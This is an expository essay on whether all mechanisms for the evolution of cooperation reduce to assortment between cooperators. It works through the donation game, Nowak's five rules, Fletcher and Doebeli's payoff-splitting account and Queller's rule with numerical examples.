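# Do all mechanisms for the evolution of cooperation reduce to assortment between cooperators?

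## The problem of cooperation and what "reduces to assortment" could mean

The problem of cooperation is to explain how natural selection can favour individuals that help others at a cost to themselves. Such help is common in nature. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed that night, vervet monkeys give alarm calls that draw a predator's attention to the caller, and sterile workers in ant and bee colonies spend their lives raising a queen's offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, which collects these cases, defines an act as altruistic if it lowers the actor's fitness, meaning its expected number of offspring, and raises another individual's. The definition doesn't depend on intentions, so it applies to insects as well as to people.

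A monkey that keeps quiet still hears the others' calls and runs less risk than they do, so it should leave more offspring, and over the generations calling should disappear. Biologists have proposed several explanations for why cooperation persists, five of which the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak listed in 2006 as distinct mechanisms, from help among relatives to help that depends on reputation. Others, including Fletcher and Doebeli in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism* (2009), hold that all such mechanisms depend on a single requirement called assortment. Whether they are right depends largely on what "assortment" means and on what it would take for one explanation to reduce to another, both of which are less clear than they look.

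### The donation game

The simplest model of the problem is the donation game. Two players meet. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b, and a defector does nothing. With b = 4 and c = 1, in units of fitness, the row player earns:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 4 | 0 |

A player earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the partner does. Yet two cooperators earn 3 each, and two defectors earn nothing. Game theorists call any game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

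Natural selection requires strategies and carriers, but not players who reason about the payoff table. A strategy is a rule for how to act, such as "always defect", and a carrier is an individual that has the strategy, whether it inherited a gene or copied a neighbour. A strategy spreads when its carriers have a higher average fitness than the carriers of the alternatives, even if some of them do very badly.

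Now suppose the population is well mixed, meaning that everyone meets partners at random, whatever their type. Let p be the share of cooperators. A cooperator receives 4 with probability p and always loses 1, so its expected payoff is 4p − 1, while a defector's is 4p. Defectors do better by 1 at every value of p, because both types receive the same amount of help on average but only cooperators give up anything to provide it.

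Suppose every individual has one offspring regardless of the game, payoffs add to that number, and offspring copy their parent. If half the population cooperates, cooperators average 2 offspring and defectors 3, so the cooperators' share falls to 40 per cent in the next generation, then to 29 and 18. Average fitness falls from 2.5 to about 1.5 over the same generations and continues towards 1. In a population made up only of cooperators, average fitness would stay at 4, but a single defector born into it would have 5 offspring and start the same decline. The result does not depend on these particular numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which two altruists get 11 each, two selfish players get 5 each, and a selfish player gets 20 from an altruist, who gets 0. The selfish type also wins there if partners meet at random.

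In the donation game, the helper gets nothing back from its own act, but many real goods also benefit their producer. For example, a bacterium that releases a useful enzyme into its surroundings can use some of it. The usual model is the public goods game, in which a group of N players, including the contributor, equally shares the benefit b of each contribution. The contributor therefore gets back b/N. Biologists call the act weakly altruistic if this return exceeds its cost c, and strongly altruistic if the return is less than c. With b = 4 and c = 1, a contributor gets back 4/3 in a group of three, which makes the act weakly altruistic, but only 4/5 in a group of five, which makes it strongly altruistic.

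Fletcher and Doebeli point out that the distinction makes no difference within a single mixed group, because defectors share the same pool and always do better than contributors by exactly the cost of contributing. It matters when payoffs are averaged over a population of randomly formed groups. Contributors and defectors then have the same average number of contributors among their companions, so their average payoffs differ only by the effect of a contributor's own act on itself. Under those conditions, weak altruism spreads and strong altruism dies out. Fontanari and Santos (2024), in *Solving the prisoner's dilemma trap in Hamilton's model*, use "strong altruism" more narrowly, for the case where the contributor gains nothing from its own contribution, and they describe it as requiring either positive assortment among cooperators or punishment of defectors. The donation game is an example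 of this case, which makes it a good test.

### Two meanings of assortment

The defectors' victory rested on random meetings, so the obvious thing to change is who meets whom. Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*, gives the condition. Write pr(C|C) for the probability that a cooperator's partner is a cooperator, and pr(C|D) for the probability that a defector's partner is one. A cooperator in the donation game expects 4 × pr(C|C) − 1 and a defector expects 4 × pr(C|D). Cooperation therefore spreads if

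[pr(C|C) − pr(C|D)] × b > c,

which with these numbers means that the difference in brackets must be more than one quarter. Suppose that half the population cooperates. If 60 per cent of cooperators' partners are cooperators, against 40 per cent of defectors' partners, cooperators earn 1.4 and defectors 1.6, and cooperation still declines. At 70 and 30 per cent they earn 1.8 and 1.2, and cooperation spreads.

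This is assortment of partners, in which cooperators meet cooperators more often than they would by chance. Skyrms treats its importance as common knowledge and quotes W. D. Hamilton, the biologist who founded the theory of help among relatives. Hamilton wrote in 1975 that "correlation between interactants is necessary if altruism is to receive positive selection". The formula is the same whatever causes the correlation. Relatives may live close together, altruists may recognise one another, or a gene for helping may also make its carriers prefer a particular habitat.

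"Assortment" can also mean that carriers of a cooperative strategy receive more helpful acts than non-carriers, whoever their partners are. We will call this assortment of help. The two senses are equivalent when each strategy always produces the same behaviour, because a carrier can then get more help only by meeting more helpers. They can differ when behaviour depends on the partner.

Fletcher and Zwick (2006), in *Unifying the Theories of Inclusive Fitness and Reciprocal Altruism*, studied a population of two strategies. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round with a partner and then repeats whatever that partner did last. Always-defect never helps. In one of their examples each pair plays ten rounds, with a benefit of 4 and a cost of 1. Four such players are enough to show the difference between the two kinds of assortment. Let three of them play tit-for-tat and one always defect, and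 split them into two pairs:

| Player | Partner | Acts of help received | Acts of help given | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always-defect | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Always-defect | Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 4 |

When three tit-for-tat players and one defector are paired off, two tit-for-tat players always meet each other and the third meets the defector. Partners are therefore not assorted, since tit-for-tat players meet each other exactly as often as expected by chance. The defector is certain to meet a tit-for-tat player, while each tit-for-tat player has only a two-in-three chance of doing so. Help is still strongly assorted, because the three tit-for-tat players receive an average of 6.7 acts of help and the defector receives 1.

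The same holds in a large population. If half the individuals play tit-for-tat, the other half defect, and everyone meets partners at random, both types have a tit-for-tat partner half the time. Yet tit-for-tat players receive 5 acts of help on average, while defectors receive 0.5. Their average payoffs are 14.5 and 2, respectively.

We speak of carriers because selection multiplies the strategy, which a tit-for-tat player has in every round, whether or not it cooperates. Counting the player as a "cooperator" only in the rounds in which it cooperates would let us keep talking about partners, since cooperators would then meet cooperators in nearly every round. But whether a player was a cooperator would then depend partly on its partner. This ambiguity is a small example of a problem West, Griffin and Gardner describe in *Social semantics*, that progress in this field often suffers because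 different people use the same term for different things.

### Three senses of "reduces"

Even if we agree on what assortment means, the claim that every mechanism reduces to it could mean three different things, each requiring different evidence.

"Reduces to assortment" could mean that assortment is a necessary condition, so costly help never spreads unless help, or partners, are assorted. A single clear counterexample would refute this. One recent candidate is *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026), which simulated 16,384 short machine-code programs that began as random bytes. The programs receive a ration of energy, run in pairs, and reproduce by writing their own code over their partner's. One instruction steals energy from the partner and wastes a fifth of what it takes. Stealing stayed rare even when partners met at random and had no memory of earlier encounters,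 a result the paper lists under the heading "Cooperation Without Memory or Assortment".

In a single encounter between these programs, refraining from theft has the payoffs of a donation game: a program gives up 0.8 units of energy and spares its partner a loss of 1. But these payoffs are measured in energy, not fitness. Jha and colleagues explain the result by the harm that theft does to the thief, since draining the shared energy slows both programs down and can stop the thief from copying itself reliably. If that harm is large enough, refraining doesn't reduce a program's number of offspring, and the programs don't test a claim about costly help. Jha and colleagues also note that programs that never steal still overwrite their partners, so they cooperate only in a fairly weak sense. The example is useful mainly because it shows how much a counterexample depends on specifying beforehand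 what the cost is and what units it is measured in.

"Reduces" could also mean that assortment is a way of accounting for the gains and losses from helping. If a strategy of costly help spreads, its carriers must gain more than they lose by helping. This is true of every such strategy, so it doesn't explain why any particular one succeeds. The ten-round game shows how freely the accounting method can be chosen. In this example, a large population is paired at random, a share p plays tit-for-tat, and the rest always defect.

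One way to compare the two strategies is to count acts of help. A tit-for-tat carrier receives 10p acts on average and a defector receives p, a difference of 9p acts, worth 36p in fitness. The carrier gives ten acts to a partner of its own kind and one to a defector, an average of 9p + 1 acts, which lowers its fitness by 9p + 1. Its net advantage over the defector is therefore 27p − 1.

The other set treats all ten rounds as one encounter. Each tit-for-tat player loses 1 and gives its partner 4, whatever the partner's strategy. When two tit-for-tat players meet, each also gets a bonus of 27. Both strategies now receive help equally, so a tit-for-tat player's advantage is its expected bonus minus the 1 it loses, which is again 27p − 1.

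Fletcher and Zwick show that the two ways of accounting for the payoffs are equivalent. Both predict that tit-for-tat will spread once it makes up more than one twenty-seventh of the population. In one, the whole effect comes from assortment of help, while in the other there is no assortment and the whole effect comes from synergy, a payoff from joint cooperation above the sum of the separate contributions. So when a formula with an assortment term predicts the outcome correctly, that is weak evidence that assortment explains it, and the same is true of synergy.

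The most ambitious reading is that assortment causes cooperation to spread, so changing assortment while holding all else fixed would change the outcome. The natural way to test this is to intervene. If cooperators prosper because offspring settle near their parents, then moving individuals around at random should remove the cooperators' advantage. In the tit-for-tat population, partners already meet at random, so the same intervention would change nothing. Removing tit-for-tat's advantage would require stopping players from responding to each other, and it is unclear whether that would remove assortment itself or something else that had produced it.

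The literature does not always separate the causal reading from the others. Fletcher and Doebeli warn against confusing methods of accounting with causes, yet they call assortment the "basic mechanism" by which altruism evolves and also use "mechanisms" for the things that generate assortment, such as limited dispersal and conditional behaviour. Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025) make a newer version of the universal claim in *Redefining Fitness*, with the same ambiguity. They argue that kin selection, reciprocity, network structure and signalling all make one player's behaviour statistically dependent on the other's, and that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma cannot emerge without such dependence. They may well be right, but the same statistical dependence can have different causes. Two siblings can act alike because they inherited the same strategy before they met, while two tit-for-tat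 players keep helping because each responds to what the other just did.

Three questions therefore need separate answers for each mechanism on Nowak's list, and for some he left out: whether the mechanism could work without assortment, whether assortment is only one of several ways to add up its effects, and whether assortment is what makes cooperation spread.

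## Nowak's five mechanisms and their thresholds

Nowak's *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006) starts from a well-mixed population, in which defectors do better than cooperators whatever the share of each. Natural selection can favour cooperation only if something is added, which Nowak calls a mechanism. Write R for what a cooperator earns from another cooperator, S for what it earns from a defector, T for what a defector earns from a cooperator, and P for what two defectors earn from each other. In the donation game, R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. Because T exceeds R and P exceeds S, defection earns more against either kind of partner, which means that it dominates cooperation. Nowak counts something as a mechanism if it changes these four payoffs so that defection no longer dominates.

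In *Transforming the Dilemma*, Taylor and Nowak (2007) compare the mechanisms by showing how each turns the prisoner's dilemma into a different game. They then analyse that game as if a well-mixed population were playing it.

| Mechanism | Parameter | Condition for cooperation | With b = 4 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | r, genetic relatedness of helper and recipient | r > c/b | r above 1/4 |
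| Direct reciprocity | w, probability that the same two players meet again | w > c/b | w above 1/4 |
| Indirect reciprocity | q, probability of knowing the partner's reputation | q > c/b | q above 1/4 |
| Network reciprocity | k, average number of neighbours | b/c > k | fewer than 4 neighbours |
| Group selection | n, maximum group size; m, number of groups | b/c > 1 + n/m | n less than 3 times m |

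Each condition amounts to a minimum benefit-to-cost ratio, but the five come from quite different models, and cooperation doesn't succeed in the same sense under all of them.

### Direct reciprocity, step by step

Suppose that two players play the donation game, and that after every round there is a probability w of another. The expected number of rounds is 1 + w + w² + …, which equals 1/(1 − w). Cooperators play tit-for-tat and defectors always defect. Two tit-for-tat players earn b − c in each round. A tit-for-tat player who meets a defector loses c in the first round and then stops helping, so the defector gains b once and nothing afterwards. The totals for the whole encounter are:

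| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | (b − c)/(1 − w) | −c |
| **Always-defect** | b | 0 |

With w = 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average. If b = 4 and c = 1, the four entries are 30, −1, 4 and 0, the same as in the ten-round game of the previous section.

Now put a single defector into a large population of tit-for-tat players. The defector earns b from each partner, while the others earn (b − c)/(1 − w). Tit-for-tat resists the invasion if

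(b − c)/(1 − w) > b.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives b − c > b − wb, so wb > c, or w > c/b. The expected benefit of a partner's help in the next round must exceed the cost of helping in this one.

In the right-hand column, a tit-for-tat player among defectors earns −c where a defector earns 0, whatever the value of w. Always-defect is therefore evolutionarily stable as well, and Nowak notes that direct reciprocity can never make cooperators dominate. If w > c/b, tit-for-tat can persist once it is common, but how it became common needs a separate explanation.

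Nowak uses tit-for-tat because if it can't resist always-defect, no cooperative strategy can. This makes w > c/b a necessary condition for direct reciprocity, but not a sufficient one, partly because the calculation ignores mistakes. Nowak and Sigmund (2007) point out in *How Populations Cohere* that a single accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players starts a long alternation of retaliation, and that in the long run the pair earn no more than players who toss a coin for every move. Win-stay, lose-shift can recover from mistakes because it repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. But in an infinitely repeated game it resists always-defect only if b/c is greater than 2, whereas the simple rule requires only that b/c be greater than 1. The rule also gives payoffs in distant rounds the same weight as immediate ones. If later payoffs are worth less,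 cooperation needs a higher w or a larger benefit.

### Three tests of success

Since both strategies can be stable, it matters how many tit-for-tat players there must be before they start to do better than defectors. Keep w = 0.9 and set c = 1. If a share p of the population plays tit-for-tat, its players earn 10(b − 1)p − (1 − p) on average and defectors earn bp. The two are equal when

p = 1/[9(b − 1)].

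Tit-for-tat spreads above this share and declines below it. The share is one twenty-seventh when b = 4, as before, and more than half when b = 1.2.

Nowak's three tests set different limits on this share. A population of cooperators is evolutionarily stable if rare defectors do worse than the cooperators around them, which requires only R > T. Cooperation is risk-dominant if cooperators do better than defectors when each make up half of the population. When both strategies are stable, risk-dominant cooperation wins from more than half of the possible starting points.

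The last test, whether a strategy is advantageous, applies to finite populations, where chance plays a part. In a population of N individuals, a single mutant whose strategy makes no difference to fitness has a probability of 1/N of eventually replacing everyone else. A strategy is advantageous if a single carrier has a better chance than that. Nowak reports that the condition is that the invader earns more than the residents when it makes up a third of the population. This holds under weak selection, meaning that the game has only a small effect on fitness.

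Applying each test to the tit-for-tat table gives:

| Test | Payoff condition | b/c must exceed | At w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionarily stable | R > T | 1/w | 1.11 |
| Risk-dominant | R + S > T + P | (2 − w)/w | 1.22 |
| Advantageous | R + 2S > T + 2P | (3 − 2w)/w | 1.33 |

The formula for p gives the same figures. Tit-for-tat needs an initial share of almost the whole population when b/c is 1.11, half when it is 1.22, and a third when it is 1.33. The three thresholds are close together because encounters last ten rounds on average. If w is 0.5, encounters last two rounds on average and the thresholds are 2, 3 and 4.

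### Indirect reciprocity

The standard model of indirect reciprocity pairs players at random, and the same two need never meet again. Cooperators help everyone except those they know to be defectors, and they know a partner's reputation with probability q. They always help each other, and they help a defector with probability 1 − q. Two cooperators earn b − c each. When a cooperator is paired with a defector, the cooperator earns −c(1 − q) and the defector earns b(1 − q).

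Dividing all four payoffs by 1 − q gives the tit-for-tat table with q in place of w, so all three thresholds carry over. A defector can exploit each partner once under direct reciprocity, but under indirect reciprocity it can exploit anyone who doesn't know its reputation.

The table simplifies reputation by leaving out the cost of finding out about a partner and assuming that cooperators never mistake one another for defectors. Most of the analytic work that Nowak describes also assumes that a reputation is either good or bad. Nowak wrote in 2006 that nobody had yet produced an exact analysis of the realistic case, where reputations come in degrees and people disagree about them because they have seen different things.

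### Relatives, networks and groups

Taylor and Nowak observe that the other three mechanisms can support unconditional cooperators, who help regardless of what others have done.

Nowak defines relatedness, the r of kin selection, as the probability of sharing a gene, which is 1/2 for brothers and 1/8 for cousins. Under the rule r > c/b, helping brothers spreads if the benefit b is more than twice the cost c, and helping cousins spreads if it is more than eight times the cost. He derives the rule in two ways. The first, from the biologist John Maynard Smith, adds r times the partner's payoff to the player's own. The second, from Alan Grafen, assumes that a fraction r of each individual's encounters are with relatives who use the same strategy and the rest are with random members of the population. If a share x of the population cooperates, cooperators then earn rb + (1 − r)bx − c and defectors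 earn (1 − r)bx. The difference is rb − c, so cooperators do better when r > c/b.

In Grafen's version, the probability of meeting a cooperator is higher for cooperators than for defectors by exactly r, which is the simplest form of assortment. Putting r into Skyrms's condition from the previous section gives the same rule. Nowak cautions that exact results for sexually reproducing organisms with two sets of chromosomes require more complicated genetics.

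In network reciprocity, individuals occupy fixed points joined by links. A cooperator loses c for each neighbour, and each neighbour gains b. At every step a random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the gap, with chances proportional to their fitness. In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) found that selection favours cooperators if b/c > k, where k is the average number of neighbours. Cooperators can form clusters in which they help one another, and a cooperator with fewer neighbours has fewer links through which defectors can exploit it.

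The corresponding payoff table moves an amount H from defectors to cooperators whenever the two types meet:

H = [(b − c)k − 2c]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)].

With b = 4, c = 1 and three neighbours, H is 1.75. A cooperator then earns 3 against a cooperator and 0.75 against a defector, while a defector earns 2.25 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, so cooperation dominates. With four neighbours, H is 1 and the two strategies do equally well. With five, H is about 0.72 and defection dominates.

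A cooperator on the network still loses 1 when a neighbour defects, even though the adjusted payoff is a gain of 0.75. The adjusted payoffs make an imaginary well-mixed population change, on average, as the networked one does. The entries in the tit-for-tat table, by contrast, are what the players earn over a whole encounter. "Transforming the game" therefore covers both changing what happens between two players and adjusting the payoffs in a calculation to account for population structure.

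The network rule assumes weak selection and a population much larger than k, and its derivation uses an approximation that follows pairs of neighbours instead of the whole network. Nowak reports that simulations on irregular networks agree well with the rule. The rule is more sensitive to how the dead are replaced, and Taylor and Nowak acknowledge that some other replacement procedures give very different results. It also requires individuals to compete for places with the same neighbours they play against. Su, Li and colleagues found that spatial structure inhibits cooperation when individuals copy strategies from people they do not interact with. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) extends the rule to networks where links differ in strength but each individual's links add up to the same total, and replaces the number of neighbours with an "effective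 degree".

The group selection rule comes from a model in Traulsen and Nowak's *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (2006). A population consists of m groups, each with at most n members, and individuals play only within their own group. Individuals with higher payoffs reproduce more often, and offspring stay in their parent's group. When a group outgrows its limit, usually one of its members dies, but occasionally the group splits in two and a randomly chosen group dies out.

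For a single cooperator's descendants to take over the population, they must first take over their own group. Selection opposes this because defectors in the same group do better. That group must then replace the others, which selection favours because groups of cooperators grow and split faster. Nowak multiplies the probabilities of these two steps and compares the product with 1/(nm), the chance that a mutant with no effect on fitness takes over. The product is greater when b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2), which is close to 1 + n/m when there are many groups.

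With 20 groups of 10, for example, the benefit must be about 1.5 times the cost. Migration raises this threshold by the average number of migrants a group accepts during its lifetime, so an average of one migrant raises it from 1.5 to 2.5. The calculation assumes that selection is weak and that groups split very rarely. Setting r = m/(m + n) turns the group table into Grafen's kin table, apart from a constant factor, but researchers dispute whether this makes the two a single mechanism.

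The five rules are better understood as exact or approximate results about simple models than as "laws of nature", as Nowak and Sigmund call them, because the thresholds depend on details such as who replaces whom or how often groups split. The results show whether increasing each parameter helps or hinders cooperation.

### Why some rules have one threshold and others three

For kin selection, network reciprocity and group selection, the same condition makes cooperation stable, risk-dominant and advantageous. This is because the donation game has a property that Taylor and Nowak call "equal gains from switching". A player who switches from cooperation to defection saves c whoever its partner is, so T − R equals P − S. These three mechanisms preserve this equality in the transformed game. Under Grafen's version of kin selection, for example, cooperators' payoff exceeds defectors' by rb −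 c whether cooperators are rare or common. If rb − c is positive, cooperators do better at every frequency, so cooperation meets all three criteria.

The equality does not hold for reciprocity. In the game with w = 0.9, switching from tit-for-tat to always-defect lowers a player's payoff by 26 if its partner plays tit-for-tat and raises it by 1 if its partner defects. Tit-for-tat players stop helping defectors but keep helping each other, so their strategy earns a higher payoff as it becomes more common. Tit-for-tat therefore needs a larger benefit to pass a test that starts with fewer tit-for-tat players.

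The single threshold depends on the donation game as well as on the mechanism. Suppose a small synergy gives two cooperators who meet an extra half unit each, raising R from 3 to 3.5. Taylor and Nowak's formulas for kin selection then make cooperation stable if r is above 1/9 and defection stable if r is below 1/4. Between those values, whichever strategy is already common persists, as it does under reciprocity. In games where joint cooperation yields less than the sum of the separate contributions, their analysis gives a range in which cooperators and defectors coexist.

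### What the list leaves out

Nowak doesn't claim that his list is complete. He mentions "green beard" models, in which cooperators recognise one another by an arbitrary label and help those who carry it. Taylor and Nowak are unsure whether these are a separate mechanism or work only when individuals are arranged in space, which would make them a case of network reciprocity. Another possibility is to let individuals refuse to play. Some cooperation then usually survives, though in Nowak's account its level rises and falls in cycles.

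Nowak denies that punishment is a mechanism. It can raise the level of cooperation, but the models of it he knew of already relied on indirect reciprocity, group selection or networks. Taylor and Nowak add that punishment extends the game from two possible actions to three. A victim who punishes a defector is using direct reciprocity, and a third party who does so is using indirect reciprocity. This classification is reasonable, but it shows that the list of mechanisms depends on more than the payoff table. A credible threat of punishment would also change what defectors earn, yet Nowak excludes it because something else has to explain why anyone punishes.

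Nowak also acknowledges that the mechanisms can be compared using more general mathematical theories that grew out of work on kin selection. These theories are based on the Price equation, which relates the change in a trait's average value to the covariance between the trait and fitness. They apply to any correlation between the behaviour of interacting individuals, whether or not they are relatives. Taylor and Nowak regard such theories, like evolutionary game theory, as methods for calculating the outcome of evolution, not as mechanisms.

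They nevertheless accept that all five mechanisms must make cooperators more likely to cooperate with one another than with defectors, and they write that one can point to assortment if one wants a unifying principle. But they call assortment "the consequence of a mechanism" and think the important question is how it comes about. Their view on whether cooperation requires assortment is therefore close to Fletcher and Doebeli's, but the two sides disagree about what counts as a mechanism. Calling assortment a consequence doesn't settle whether it is also a cause. Limited movement, for example, can produce clusters of cooperators, and those clusters can then allow cooperation to spread.

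Nowak's derivations support that causal reading better for some mechanisms than for others. Grafen's derivation of the kin rule assumes only that a fraction r of encounters are with one's own type, so any cause of that pattern other than kinship would produce the same threshold. The derivation for direct reciprocity assumes nothing about who meets whom, so if the mechanism depends on assortment, it must be assortment of help.

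## The assortment account: cooperators must receive more help than defectors

Hamilton published his theory of help among relatives in 1964, and over the next two decades he and others worked out how much of it holds without relatedness. Hamilton's 1975 model, like one that David Sloan Wilson developed independently, divides a population into small temporary groups to test whether a gene can spread if its carriers benefit their group. *Genetic hitchhiking can promote the initial spread of strong altruism*, which describes both models, explains that strong altruism spreads only if its benefits go preferentially to other altruists, as can happen when altruists help relatives.

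In 1982, Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza modelled a population in which a fraction m of meetings are with one's own type and the rest are random. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* compares this model with Hamilton's rule, the condition rb > c for help among relatives. Grafen's derivation of that rule makes the same assumption about meetings, so m takes the place of r. In 1985, David Queller replaced the partner's genes with the partner's behaviour, so that a gene for helping can spread if its carriers receive enough help, whatever genes the providers have.

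Fletcher and Doebeli's 2009 paper develops this last idea into a general account of altruism. The account covers reciprocity as well as kinship because it uses assortment of help. It is based on a simple division of each individual's payoff.

### Splitting the payoff

Fletcher and Doebeli use the public goods game with groups of N players. They split a player's payoff into the part that comes from its own act and the part that comes from the other players' acts. They call the others' behaviour the player's interaction environment. A cooperator gets b/N − c from its own act, and a defector gets nothing from its own. Each other cooperator in the group adds b/N to the player's payoff, whichever type the player is.

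This division shows why defectors always do better by c within a single group. A cooperator is not its own companion, so it has one fewer cooperating companion than a defector. The share it gets back from its own contribution only makes up for this, so it is still worse off by the cost of contributing, c.

A population contains many groups, however, and the two types may be spread unevenly among them. Let e_C be the average number of cooperating companions that a cooperator has, and e_D the average number that a defector has. The average payoffs are then:

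| | From its own act | From others' acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | b/N − c | e_C × b/N |
| **Defector** | 0 | e_D × b/N |

Cooperation spreads if the first row adds up to more than the second:

e_C × b/N + b/N − c > e_D × b/N.

Multiplying by N/b and rearranging gives

e_C − e_D > cN/b − 1.

In groups of five with b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator gets back 0.6 of its own contribution, so it loses 0.4 by contributing. It gains 0.6 from each cooperating companion. To do as well as a defector, it therefore needs on average 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, more cooperating companions than the defector has, which matches the formula.

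Suppose that half the groups in a large population contain four cooperators and one defector, and the other half contain one cooperator and four defectors:

| | Cooperator earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| **Groups with four cooperators** | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| **Groups with one cooperator** | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| **Average over the population** | 1.04 | 0.96 |

Defectors earn more than cooperators within each kind of group but less overall, because four fifths of the cooperators live in groups where cooperation is common, compared with one fifth of the defectors. Cooperators have 2.4 cooperating companions on average and defectors have 1.6. The difference of 0.8 is just above the threshold.

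If half the groups had three cooperators and the other half had two, these averages would be reversed, and cooperators would earn 0.56 against the defectors' 1.44. Random grouping gives both types an average of two cooperating companions, and cooperators then earn 0.4 less than defectors.

The inequality also applies to weak altruism. With b = 10, a contributor gets back 2 for the 1 it contributes, and the threshold falls to −0.5. Cooperators can then spread even if they have slightly fewer cooperating companions than defectors do. But if every group contains exactly one cooperator, cooperators have no cooperating companions and defectors have one each. Cooperators then get 1 and defectors get 2, so cooperation declines even though each contributor gains from its own act. Fletcher and Doebeli use this case against the view that weak altruism spreads simply because it benefits the altruist.

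### Help from carriers of a different gene

In the groups above, cooperators share a gene for cooperating, so the help that carriers receive comes from other carriers. Fletcher and Doebeli devised a thought experiment to separate receiving help from sharing a gene with the helper. In it, some bacteria release a useful enzyme, which reduces their own fitness. Allele A at one place in the genome switches on production, as does allele B at another. Bacteria with both alleles die, so the population consists of A carriers, B carriers and defectors, which have neither allele.

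The bacteria interact in pairs, with prisoner's dilemma payoffs. An experimenter pairs every A carrier with a B carrier and every defector with another defector. Both helping alleles spread until no defectors remain, even though no bacterium has ever helped another carrier of its own helping allele.

The result holds even if helping is fatal. Suppose each carrier of A or B has a probability q of bursting before it reproduces, which releases the enzyme to its partner. A carrier's expected payoff is (1 − q)qb, the chance that it survives times the chance that its partner bursts times the benefit. This is highest at q = 1/2, where it equals b/4. With b = 8, carriers average 2, and they replace the defectors if defectors paired with each other average less than that. If every carrier burst, none would reproduce, so q must be below 1.

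Fletcher and Doebeli admit that the set-up is very artificial. Selection changes the frequencies of particular alleles, and A spreads without any help from copies of itself, even if one treats "carries a gene for helping" as the relevant trait and says that the experimenter has paired like with like. So genetic similarity between helper and recipient is not logically necessary. But the example gives no reason to think that altruism in nature often evolves without it, since something in nature would have to identify helpers and match them across different genes, as the experimenter does. Every helping lineage also benefits from its own helping, because the experimenter would pair descendants that lost the allele with defectors.

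### Queller's rule

Queller's rule expresses the same idea for any behaviour, including behaviour that depends on circumstances:

Cov(G, P_O) × b > Cov(G, P_A) × c.

Here G is 1 if an individual carries the gene and 0 if not, P_A is how much help the individual gives, and P_O is how much its partner gives. Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The left side is therefore large if carriers tend to have helpful partners, and the right side is large if carriers tend to help more than non-carriers.

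For a gene that individuals either have or lack, each covariance is the difference between the carriers' average and the non-carriers' average, multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the carriers' share of the population. The factor p(1 − p) cancels, leaving the condition that the extra help carriers receive must raise their fitness by more than the extra help they give lowers it. The assortment coefficient r is the extra help received divided by the extra help given, so the rule becomes rb > c.

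This r can differ greatly from genetic relatedness. Suppose that in the enzyme example 10 per cent of the bacteria carry A, 10 per cent carry B and 80 per cent carry neither. Every A carrier both gives and receives help, but only one ninth of the other bacteria do. The extra help that A carriers receive equals the extra help they give, so r is 1. Relatedness instead compares how often the partners of A carriers and the partners of other bacteria carry A. None of the A carriers' partners carry it, but one ninth of the other bacteria's partners do, so relatedness is −1/9. With this relatedness, Hamilton's rule wrongly predicts that A will decline when b = 4 and c = 1.

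Fletcher, Zwick and colleagues (2006), in *What's wrong with inclusive fitness?*, had already applied Queller's rule to sterile insect workers. A queen and her workers can carry the same gene for sterility, which only the workers express, so one can't infer an individual's behaviour from its genes. Queller's version instead looks at whether queens with the gene receive more help than queens without it. Fletcher, Zwick and colleagues conclude that the workers' relatedness to the queen doesn't matter, only the help she gets. This is correct about what the calculation needs, but kinship still produces the assortment in this case. The workers' help reaches a queen with the gene because they inherited the gene from her and stayed to help her.

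The advantage of Queller's version is clearer where relatedness has no obvious meaning. In slides for a 2010 talk, *Theories and Models of the Evolution of Altruism*, Fletcher applies it to partnerships between two species. Helpers in one species spread if r times the benefit they get from the other species exceeds their own cost. In one of his examples, helpers in the first species bear a cost of 2 to provide a benefit of only 1.5, while helpers in the second bear a cost of 0.1 to provide a benefit of 5. Helping can spread in the first species if r is above 0.4, even though the cost of each act exceeds the benefit it provides, because the help received in return is worth 5.

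### A condition that cannot fail

Strong altruists lose by their own acts, so if carriers of a gene for strong altruism do better than non-carriers, the difference must come from what others do. In the groups of five, a cooperator loses 0.4 by its own act and a defector loses nothing, so cooperators can earn more than defectors only if others give them over 0.4 more than they give defectors. This follows from addition alone, whatever the facts about genes, groups or memory, so no observation could contradict it.

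Fletcher's slides simplify Queller's rule to the condition that carrying the gene must covary with net fitness benefits. He notes that the requirement of a higher average payoff "is true of any trait!", so it applies to sharp eyesight as much as to altruism. Researchers sometimes cite the assortment requirement as if it were a discovery about cooperation. *Using Social Network Methods to Test for Assortment of Prosociality*, a study of Korean high school students, introduces its subject by stating that any successful model of cooperation has an assortment feature. This is true for costly help, but the success of those models is not evidence for it, because a model in which costly help spread without assortment of help would contain an arithmetic error.

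The assortment condition is useful even though it must always hold for cooperation to evolve. It rules out explanations that mention only how much a group gains from cooperation, because those gains must go more to carriers of the cooperative trait than to non-carriers. It also identifies a quantity to measure. Finally, it shows that genetic similarity is only one source of the required assortment, so biologists who considered similarity indispensable were mistaken.

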